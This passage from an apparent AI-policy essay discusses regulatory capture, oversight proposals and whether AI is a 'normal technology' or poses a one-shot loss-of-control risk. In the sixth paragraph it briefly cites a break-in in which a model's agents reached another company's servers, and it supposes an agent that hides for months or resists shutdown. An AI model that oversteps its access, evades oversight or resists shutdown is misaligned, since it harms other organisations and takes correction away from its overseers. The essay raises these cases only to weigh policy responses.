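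An agency that depends on companies for its facts and its future staff may start to see problems the way those companies do. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery. A handful of developers care a great deal about the wording of an audit rule and can pay lawyers to comment on every draft, while most of the public will never hear of the rule. An official who hopes to work for one of those developers has another reason to accommodate them.

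Faster lawmaking can make regulatory capture more likely. A technical revision of an agency's rules may draw attention only from the companies it affects, whereas a bill in Congress also draws reporters, unions and rival lobbyists. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether outside assessors were independent of the AI industry. Congress could ask for a similar report on the under secretary's office. It could also require officials to disclose their meetings with companies and to wait two years before taking a job at one of those companies.

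Lobbyists don't always win, even when they have much more money than their opponents. CCIA testified against a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote was a much bigger defeat for supporters of preemption. Industry may do better in Congress by preventing votes than by winning them, since a bill that never reaches the floor leaves the law unchanged.

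### Normal technology or a single chance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the law is better able to keep pace with AI than it appears. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. On this view, how fast organisations adopt AI matters more than what models can do in tests, and slow adoption gives courts, regulators and insurers time to respond. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks.

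Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose drastic measures against superintelligence. They would rather make society better able to withstand failures, for example by strengthening computer security. They think restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies could make things worse, because a failure at one of them would then affect everyone.

Others, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that people may get only one chance to build superintelligence safely. Existing institutions learned to prevent plane crashes by investigating many of them, which was possible because each crash left people able to investigate it. Even a 1% annual chance of an irreversible loss of control would add up to about 18% over twenty years. Better institutions could lower that chance by learning from smaller failures, but only if those failures came first and resembled the large one.

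The argument that AI is a normal technology is more convincing about jobs than about loss of control. Employers have so far adopted AI unevenly, and although a slow legal response would hurt many people, lawmakers could still pass better laws later.

Slow adoption does much less to delay loss of control. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in had no customers, and its agents reached another company's servers without any employer having to reorganize its work. AI companies are also the fastest to adopt their own products, and METR's study suggests that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security would probably have prevented the break-in. Their case is weaker for an agent that could hide for months or resist being shut down.

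Both sides can support incident reports and better monitoring, which are useful whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They disagree about permits and bans, which impose heavy burdens now to prevent something that has never happened. People who expect a series of recoverable accidents can reasonably wait for more evidence, but waiting is too risky for those who think the first serious accident could be unrecoverable.
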